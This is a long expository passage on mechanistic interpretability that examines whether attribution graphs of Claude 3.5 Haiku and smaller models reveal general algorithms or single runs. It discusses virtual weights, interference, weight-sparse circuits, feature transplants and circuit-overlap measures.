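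How much a single graph can reveal depends on whether the model has a single algorithm. If Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same method for every sum, the graph for 36+59 shows one use of the method that also produces the answer to 20+30. If it has only an unorganized collection of rules, the graph shows the rules that applied to 36+59, and 20+30 may depend on others.

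## Whether the connections in a graph hold for every input

The graph for 36+59 has a link from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "sum ends in 5", and part of that link's strength comes from weights that are the same on every prompt. Those weights are general information, so they could support the view that a graph shows part of the algorithm. But a constant weight may have no effect on other prompts, which would fit the view that a graph explains only one run. The right view depends partly on the route by which one feature affects another.

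### Three routes between features

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three routes by which one feature can affect a later one: direct, attention and indirect. On the direct route, the earlier feature writes to the residual stream, and the later feature reads what it wrote at the same position. On the attention route, one or more attention heads carry the information, usually to another position, before the later feature reads it. On the indirect route, the earlier feature affects features in between, which then affect the later one. A single link in a graph is the sum of the direct and attention routes, while the indirect route appears as a chain of links.

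Only the direct route has a simple weight that is the same on every prompt: the source feature's contribution along it is the feature's activity multiplied by a fixed number. Normalization rescales all the later feature's inputs by a factor that varies with the prompt, but this doesn't change their relative sizes.

The attention route also depends on where the heads attend. If a head would pass on a contribution of 10 from a position that got all of its attention, it passes on 9 when that position gets 90% and 1 when it gets 10%. Researchers could list a fixed weight for every head, but they would also need to know where each head attends on each input, and the list would leave out routes through several heads in a row.

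One feature's indirect effect on another depends on which features between them are active. On 36+58, the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature is inactive, so a feature for a first number ending in 6 can't affect later features through it.

Ameisen and colleagues call the fixed number for the direct route a virtual weight. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, it is

$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{enc,t} \right\rangle$$

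The sum is everything the source writes at the layers between the two features. The angle brackets mean multiplying each number in this total by the matching number in the target's encoder weights and adding the results. This is the formula for a link's weight without the matrix $J$, which is unnecessary when nothing travels through attention.

For example, in a residual stream of only three numbers, the source might write (1, 0, 1) at one layer and (1, 1, 0) at the next, a total of (2, 1, 1). If the target's encoder weights are (3, −1, 0), the virtual weight is 6 − 1 + 0 = 5.

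Researchers can calculate virtual weights without running the model. A full table of them would include the idle connections that a single graph leaves out, so it would come closer to structural transparency.

### Interference

Many entries in such a table would be misleading, because the residual stream contains far fewer numbers than there are features. On a sheet of paper, two lines can cross at right angles, but a third line through the same point can't be at right angles to both. Similarly, what one feature writes usually overlaps slightly with what a later feature reads, and among millions of features, some of these accidental overlaps are large. Because of this overlap, called interference, two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them that never affects the model's output.

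Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of interference in their 18-layer research model. Many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They then checked the connections of 1,000 features from their addition graphs on about 150 million text tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in this sample. The researchers consider this suggestive but not conclusive, since a larger sample might have included texts on which both features were active.

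Turner, Wu and Batson found a clearer case in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). The model could complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest virtual weight from the text token "IN" to the output scores promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other routes usually outweigh it, so it does little harm. The connection runs from a text token to an output score without passing through any features, so it can't be an artifact of poorly chosen features.

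A virtual weight is general only in a weak sense. It measures how much one feature would contribute directly to another if the first were active, but it doesn't show whether the connection matters on any real input.

### Correcting for co-activation

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues used data on which features are active together. On one text token, the source contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to the target's raw input, where $a_s$ is the source's activity. The researchers average this contribution over many text tokens, counting it as zero wherever the target is inactive:

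$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\right] V_{st}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. The result is the expected residual attribution (ERA).

Weakly active features often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so the researchers preferred to count each text token in proportion to the target's activity $a_t$. A weighted average is the sum of the weighted values divided by the sum of the weights, which gives

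$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[a_t\, a_s V_{st}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[a_t\right]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[a_t\, a_s\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[a_t\right]}\, V_{st}$$

The virtual weight can move outside the average because it is constant. The result is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA).

This invented example uses ten text tokens. In pair A, the source has an activity of 2 on two tokens, and the target has an activity of 1 on four others. In pair B, the source has an activity of 4 on four tokens, and the target has an activity of 2 on those four and one more.

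| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 8 | 0.5 |
| Average product of the two activities | 0 | 3.2 |
| Average activity of the target | 0.4 | 1 |
| TWERA | 0 ÷ 0.4 × 8 = 0 | 3.2 ÷ 1 × 0.5 = 1.6 |

Pair A has the larger virtual weight by a factor of 16, but the correction removes it entirely and keeps pair B.

For the feature for names of games, the correction removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. But it also gave high scores to many connections with extremely small virtual weights. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the scores rely heavily on co-activation and change the ranking more than removing interference would require.

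*Circuit Insights* adds that the scores depend on the dataset used to measure co-activation. The same pair of features could have different scores in a sample of computer code and a sample of novels. A corrected weight therefore describes what usually happens in a certain body of text, and researchers can calculate it only by observing many runs. This partly supports the view that a graph explains one run, because here too the general information comes from other runs.

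The correction also hides inhibition. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a raw input of 5 when the feature for a familiar name is inactive, and the name feature has a virtual weight of −8 to it. When the name feature has an activity of 1, the raw input falls to −3 and the "can't answer" feature is inactive. If this happens every time the name appears, the two features are never active together, so the TWERA score is 0. Pair A scored 0 because its connection did nothing, but this connection determines whether the model answers. The more reliably one feature suppresses another, the harder it is to find the connection this way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this problem to the way single graphs leave out inactive features.

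Both scores also cover only the direct route and leave out attention.

### All sums from 0 to 99

Ameisen and colleagues had the most success when they narrowed the domain to addition. They kept only the Claude 3.5 Haiku features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts, and examined the uncorrected virtual weights between those features. This excluded most features whose connections would be irrelevant to addition. For the 18-layer model, they published a similar map of 2,931 features.

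Most of the connections in this smaller set made sense. Features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and "ends in 7 plus ends in 8" both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. The graph for 36+59 shows only the first connection. The arrangement matches the single-prompt graph but covers many more sums. Ameisen and colleagues call it a "Graph of Heuristics" because it shows how the simple rules that Nikankin and colleagues had found build on one another.

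This is good evidence that some links in the graph for 36+59 are general. But the map doesn't show how attention brings information about the two numbers to the equals sign, and a connection on it may contribute little to the answer for a particular sum. The cut-off of 10 prompts also excludes any feature active on only one sum. If Haiku had a feature for recalling that 20+30 is 50, the map would leave it out. The map is therefore evidence that these features are connected in the same way throughout the domain, but not that the model uses them for every sum.

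The researchers had a smaller success with refusals, where they found that features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. A graph of one refused request would probably show only the kinds relevant to that request, so the global weights again added information.

Apart from these cases, Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections "rather difficult to understand". They think circuit research should aim for units that make sense, and connections that are valid, across all inputs. They say their work falls short of this "by only offering a locally valid attribution graph".

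### Separating real connections from interference

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives interference as the main reason Anthropic's researchers began studying single prompts. A graph of one prompt avoids the problem because it includes only active features. Olah and colleagues call their note preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence, but they suggest that interference may be the fundamental obstacle to a general account of a model's circuits.

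The researchers studied small artificial networks in which they knew what the connections should be. One network had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them, so the only useful connections were those from each feature to itself. They trained two copies of this network from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex network, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them.

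Another way to identify interference is to remove a weight and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they stay the same or improve, the weight is interference. Olah and colleagues warn that this takes too much computation for a large model. The largest Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, which would make hundreds of trillions of pairs to test.

Turner and colleagues applied this test to samples of weights in their one-layer model. They rewrote the model as direct connections between text tokens, positions, features and output scores, along with weights for the attention patterns. This expanded its 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million virtual weights. They measured how much each weight affected the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. For the sampled weights, they also measured whether the effect was helpful.

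Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect increased the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85% increased it by 0.07. Nearly all the weights with the largest effects were helpful, but those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful. About half of the sampled weights helped at least slightly on average. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would require 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is more weights than the model itself had.

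Their measure of effectiveness also handles inhibition better than TWERA. For connections to features, the researchers calculate what the target's activity would have been without the weight, including whether the target would have become active. This helped explain a feature that was strongly active only at line breaks in computer code. Negative direct weights from other kinds of blank space kept the feature inactive there unless the input from attention was unusually strong. These weights mattered more than the largest positive ones, which came from positions in the text and whose input the attention route mostly cancelled. Looking only at the largest virtual weights would have wrongly suggested that the feature was tracking position.

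Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading general circuits. They suspect that the units are the problem, and that describing the same model in other units, such as parts of speech, might let researchers discard the vast majority of connections and interpret the small, helpful set that remains.

### Models with few connections

Another approach is to train a language model with so few connections that people can read them directly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by repeatedly setting all but the largest weights to zero during training. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. These models need no transcoder, and their circuits include the attention computation that attribution graphs normally take as given.

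The researchers tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with all other units fixed at their average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall prediction error.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has only nine connections. One unit detects the opening mark and another represents whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

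In an online announcement of the same title (2025), Gao described the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". They are more general than attribution graphs because each covers a whole task, but a task is still a narrow domain. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine. Gao and colleagues also found that some units, though not all, kept exactly the same meaning across the training data.

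A circuit for closing lists shows how useful this more general knowledge can be. The model must close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Creel expects someone who knows how a program's parts fit together to be able to predict how it will handle new inputs.

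Other circuits found in this way may be misleading. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on small models trained on stories. One task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of such sentences. Those circuits got the original sentences right by a method that the model itself did not use.

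Drori also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. This suggests that the search can produce a circuit for something the model never learned to do. Drori blames the search method, not the sparse training, and notes that the replication set the removed units to zero, while the original work set them to their averages. This difference may have made the replication's circuits less faithful. The successful prediction about long lists is stronger evidence for that circuit, because the researchers confirmed it in the complete model. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, because researchers don't prune the graphs directly for good performance, but would like someone to check.

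Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, found where in a sample of ordinary text the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The rule could apply to at most half of the text, because a rule covering everything would pass too easily.

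In repeated tests, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable short rule for when the weight matters, as did 9.6% of those from Drori's sparse model. The figures for two ordinary models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training therefore made individual connections much easier to describe, but most still had no such rule. The rules also don't cover what a weight contributes to the computation.

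These results are hard to extend to a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models to match the internal activity of an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and transferred that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to write the other mark. This is a promising way to study existing models, but so far they have tried it only on a small model and simple tasks.

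### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether the connections for addition are general by deriving a fixed set of connections from some of the 10,000 sums and using it to predict the graphs for the rest. The set would have to include inhibition and the attention route, and state when each connection operates. The researchers would also need to check the predicted effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, because virtual weights belong to the replacement model. If the predictions were accurate, they could treat a link in the graph for 36+59 as one use of a general connection. If predicting the links required recording new values from each prompt, that link would be evidence only about the run on 36+59.

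## Whether the same mechanism appears on other prompts

Researchers can test a general claim by checking whether the same mechanism operates on several prompts. A mechanism is a set of parts and their effects on one another and on the output. This test doesn't require a complete map of the connections between features.

### Moving features from one prompt to another

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or memorized a similar sentence. The graph contained both a two-step route and a direct one. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", but the Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

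The researchers then built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same shape, with California as the middle step and Sacramento as the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the similar graphs alone, because features from one prompt had the predicted effect in another. Substituting features from prompts about other places also worked, although features for places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism. They tested all these substitutions only in the Dallas prompt.

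In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran a much larger version of this test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They used 50 prompts, one for each US state, and tried to change each state's answer to that of every other state, for a total of 50 × 49 = 2,450 swaps. In each swap, they suppressed features for the original city, state or capital and amplified the corresponding features for the new one. They also tried three other kinds of two-step question. As a control, they repeated the swaps with the same number of random features from the same layers.

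| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The gap between the last two columns shows that the labelled features keep much of their role from one prompt to the next. A swap counted as a success if any combination of city, state and capital features worked, at a strength found by searching, but the random features had the same advantages, so the search doesn't explain the gap. Amplifying features for Sacramento can make the model output "Sacramento" without any step from California to its capital, so the 72.8% doesn't measure how often the model reasons in two steps.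 The low rate for paintings also shows that a good result on one kind of two-step question may not carry over to another, even in the same model.

### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, and these features were active in many languages. Separate features represented the language and promoted the right word for "large".

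Swapping in features from English prompts supported this account. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt. The synonym features had to be set to six times their activity on their original prompt, which is unnaturally strong, but they began to work at about the same strength in each language.

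The case rests on three prompts and a few English donors, and the measured similarity depends heavily on what researchers count. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) had enough influence on the answer to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The most interesting link, from antonyms to largeness, seems to work by changing where attention heads attend. These graphs don't explain that process, so the researchers could not compare the link across the three languages.

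The researchers also ran a wider test, which covered features but not the connections between them. They took paragraphs on many topics, with translations, and measured how many features were active on both versions of each paragraph. In the middle layers, a paragraph and its translation shared far more features than two unrelated paragraphs did, and they shared more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

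### Addition in unrelated texts

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in the graph for 36+59 is also active on texts with no plus sign. One of Lindsey and colleagues' three examples is a table of astronomical measurements. Each measurement period lasts 38 or 39 minutes, so one that begins at minute 6 should end at about minute 45. The feature is active where the model predicts that 45.

Another example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published one volume a year starting in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. In the graph for this citation, the researchers recognized five features from their graphs of simple sums. These worked with features for the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies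 the last digit.

In this result, part of the addition mechanism appears well outside the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=". The researchers tested its causal role, but on only one citation, and they don't know how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

A feature can also appear on two prompts but contribute to the answer in different ways. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27, the features for 4 + 5 still push it towards outputting "9". Other features indicate that the expression isn't finished, and combined with these, the 4 + 5 features lead to 27. Someone who only checked whether the features were present would miss this difference.

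### Features that are too specific

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features were less general in larger transcoders.

A larger transcoder has room for more features, and training often splits a broad feature into narrower ones. One feature might respond when "during" is about to introduce a war, and another when it is about to introduce a medical procedure. A broad feature can also stop responding to cases that a narrower feature covers. The researchers' example is a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Smaller transcoders might reduce the problem, but they would capture less of what the model does.

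The twelve prompts are therefore weak evidence that the model has several ways of choosing "during". It may have a single mechanism that the transcoder has split into several parts.

Supernodes can create the opposite error by making different mechanisms look the same. Suppose two features promote "during" on the first prompt and two different ones promote it on the second. A researcher who groups all four as "say 'during'" will draw the same box in both diagrams. But if one pair takes its input from features for dates and the other from features for medicine, the two prompts may depend on different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information and makes it hard to study how well mechanisms generalize.

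The similar boxes in the Dallas and Oakland graphs could be misleading for the same reason, which is why the transplant matters so much. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They could still have grouped features expecting the two prompts to work alike. One of the Texas features, for example, responds to text about the state's law and government, which makes no difference on the Dallas prompt but could on another.

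### Grouping features by their behaviour on many prompts

Two recent methods replace the researcher's judgement with measurements from several prompts. In probe prompting, a language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and fixed rules sort the features by where they are most active. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active at "is", so it looked like a feature for that word. On the variations it was also most active at "the" and "as", always just before "capital", and the rules labelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

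Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic groups with the only available hand-made set, which was for the Dallas prompt. They tried to change the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin". The automatic groups for Dallas succeeded on 40 of the 49 and the hand-made ones on 38, so automatic grouping did about as well as a person, at least on this prompt.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group parts of a model by what affects them and what they affect. Their units are the model's own neurons. On each prompt, they record how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. They then compare two neurons by their inputs, which gives a similarity $a$, and by their outputs, which gives a similarity $o$. Both are 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, and the researchers set negative values to 0. The combined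 score is

$$s = \frac{2ao}{a + o}$$

If both similarities are 0.9, the score is 0.9, but if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the score is only 0.18. So two neurons must resemble each other in both respects to end up in the same group. The researchers average the score over all the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph. They then choose the number of groups, and an algorithm sorts the neurons into them.

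The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about state capitals and recovered groups for the city, the state and the answer. Another language model described each group. To score a description, the researchers had a model use it to predict the group's inputs and outputs, then calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. For inputs, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 and the human ones 0.78. For outputs, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the automatic descriptions, because each was the best-scoring of several attempts.

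ADAG makes grouping repeatable, but it would not easily solve the problem with "during". Two units that never appear in the same graph get a score of 0, even if their roles are very similar, so the algorithm could group them only through other units that resemble both. Averaging could also hide changes in a unit's role on a few prompts.

### The prompts on which the method worked

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, though they say the share is hard to quantify. This limits what anyone can conclude from a collection of published graphs. Suppose researchers try 100 prompts of one kind, understand the graphs for 25, and find the same mechanism in every one. Even though all 25 graphs agree, the mechanism could operate on anywhere from 25 to all 100 of the prompts.

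The failures are unlikely to be a random sample, because frozen attention and error nodes cause more problems on some kinds of prompt than on others. The model may well handle the prompts that fail differently from the ones that produce readable graphs. The published cases also had to be interesting, which probably favours elegant mechanisms over messy ones.

This selection weakens claims about how common a mechanism is, but not claims that it exists. Researchers can reduce the problem by using a complete set of prompts and reporting failures as well as successes. Birardi and Paulo did this with all 50 states. They found, for example, that Nevada, Maine and Vermont rarely worked as the new state in a swap, probably because the model gave their capitals a low probability even without intervention.

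### Circuits for a whole task

Before attribution graphs, researchers usually began with a task and looked for one circuit that performed it. The best-known example is the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in a 2023 paper for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* states the algorithm in three steps: find all the names, remove the repeated one, and output the one that remains. In the circuit, some attention heads suppress the repeated name and others, called name movers, produce the remaining one.

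A circuit of this kind has a stated domain, so it looks much more like a general claim about the model's algorithm than a graph of one prompt does. But the usual way of finding one assumes that the model handles the whole domain in the same way. Researchers score each connection's importance on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. The average can't distinguish a connection that scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest from one that scores 0.5 on all of them.

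Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that this matters in practice. They measured how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the full model $G$ with

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one and $\varnothing$ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing.

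The first experiment mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts, addition and entity binding (remembering which object was in which box). In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition, so the model handles the two tasks differently. But a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

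The researchers then varied the wording, subject matter or complexity of the prompts within each task, for example by adding a third person to the sentence about John and Mary. They found a separate circuit for each version and tested it on the other versions. The table counts pairs of versions, in up to three models, by whether each version's circuit worked about as well on the other version as that other version's own circuit did.

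| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Some scores fell sharply, as in Qwen2.5 7B, where the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because one version may use the other's whole mechanism plus something more, or the two may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. The seven complete failures are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms within one task. None of them involved addition, which is mildly encouraging for general claims about sums, but only five pairs tested addition, all from one model and with single-token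 answers.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by their patterns of important connections before looking for circuits. This separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. On the other pairs, the resulting circuits did not consistently differ from each other more than circuits found after dividing the prompts at random.

### The indirect-object circuit, one prompt at a time

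In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) returned to the indirect-object task and traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For every attention head that matters, their method finds the signals that made the head attend where it did. They varied the wording and the order of the names, then grouped the circuits by similarity.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second, and changes in wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, wording mattered more, and the circuits fell into many small groups. So researchers who varied only the wording would have found one consistent circuit in GPT-2 and several in Pythia.

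GPT-2 used many of the same heads for both groups, including an important name mover, but that head received different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it found "Kelly" through a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal can't identify the answer when the correct name comes first, and there the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

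The three-step algorithm is a fair summary of both groups, because in each the model ends up with the name that isn't repeated. But it leaves out how the model finds that name, which GPT-2 does in two ways. Whether the prompts share a mechanism therefore depends on how detailed the general claim is. The evidence is also limited to prompts that the model completed correctly, because Franco and colleagues traced only those. GPT-2 small gets about one in five wrong, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

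### How much overlap is enough

Researchers usually compare two circuits or graphs by dividing the number of parts they share by the number of parts in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two graphs have 30 features each and share 20, they contain 40 distinct features and their overlap $J$ is 20/40, or 0.5. The results so far suggest that no value of $J$ separates the same mechanism from different ones. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

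Two circuits can also do the same job with very little overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could perform the indirect-object task with all the others switched off. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, about 4% of the two sets combined, while random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Removing either set from the full model reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly the same as guessing between the two names.

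Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task and that no single circuit should be called *the* mechanism. The search may instead have assembled circuits that the model doesn't normally use, as Drori found with a nonsense task. Either way, low overlap between two circuits is poor evidence that the model handles two prompts differently, because the circuits found here overlapped little even though they came from the same task.

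High overlap can also mislead. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues built graphs for 100 prompts for each of four concepts, including sentiment and reasoning. These graphs explain how strongly the model represents a concept, rather than why it chose a particular word. They varied considerably between prompts, but the features that best predicted the concept's strength appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers interpret these features as a stable core.

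Some of that core seems to reflect the kind of text rather than the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared on 87 of 100 prompts, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews. A feature that appeared on 71 of the reasoning prompts responds to phrases such as "formal or casual", which were common in those questions. A prompt with similar wording that requires a different computation would be a better comparison than a random feature, which is too easy a test. For example, the graphs for 36+59 and 59−36 would share features for the two numbers and for arithmetic in general, but researchers could not infer from those features whether the model adds and subtracts in the same way.

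Comparing mechanisms across prompts also requires using the same tracing method. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, Birardi and Paulo's graph has a group for Texas. Franco and colleagues traced the same prompt in the same model, but their description has no Texas step. They describe an attention head that detects geographic associations at "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the sentence. This difference can't come from the model, since both used the same one. Franco and colleagues' method doesn't trace what goes into the MLP blocks, so the Texas step may be hidden there.

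Overlap is evidence of a shared mechanism if it is clearly greater than the overlap with similarly worded prompts that need a different computation, and if the shared parts have the same causes and effects on both prompts. Transplants test the second condition most directly. The Dallas and Oakland prompts meet it for the step from state to capital. The two groups of sentences in GPT-2 share a name mover but don't meet the condition for the signals that reach it. Nobody has reported this test for "during".

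Researchers could apply the same check to addition. Replacing the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the year in the *Polymer* citation from 1995 to 1998. If the feature has the same role in ordinary sums, the swap should also change 95 to 98 on 36+59, 16+79 and 46+49. On 20+30, a corresponding swap of last-digit features should change the final 0 unless the model retrieves a memorized answer.

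## Whether experiments on the model single out one algorithm

A perturbation experiment changes something inside the model partway through a run and records what follows, so it shows what the model would have done if the run had gone differently, which a trace can't show. If an engineer ran Program A on input 4 and overwrote the 4 with 12 before the test, the program would multiply, a step that doesn't appear in the trace of a normal run on 4. Perturbations can therefore support claims about the algorithm that a graph alone can't. Those claims are weaker when more rival accounts would have predicted the same results.

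### Suppressing digits in 36+59

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph for 36+59 by suppressing one supernode at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku, setting each feature in it to the negative of its original activity. Suppressing the features for either number's final digit weakened the final-digit path all the way to the answer but left the rough-size path mostly intact. When they suppressed the features for the numbers' rough sizes, the rough-size path weakened and the final-digit path stayed mostly intact. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate in the original model as well as in the replacement model.

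The model's new answers are harder to explain. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98. A simple explanation is that it used the other final digit, 9, twice, since 9+9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that readers should treat such "numerology" cautiously.

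The answer 98 is also puzzling. The closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, so the model did not simply combine a new last digit with an estimate of 92. According to the researchers, other signals about size preserved the tens digit. The experiments therefore support the claim of separate paths but don't establish the rule for combining them, which a person would need to predict the model's answer to another sum.

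### How well graphs predict perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in the graph in turn, measured how much the later features changed, and compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that both measures rank the pairs identically and 0 means no relation. Graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. But the comparison ignored signs, so it did not test whether the graph correctly showed one feature exciting or inhibiting another.

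Another test measured mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely the replacement model's responses to perturbations match the original's. The researchers made the same change in the 18-layer research model and in its local replacement model, then compared the effects at each later layer. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Errors compounded over further layers, so the direction of the effects became gradually less accurate and their size could become badly wrong. A graph is therefore more reliable about a feature's immediate effects than about a long chain of steps.

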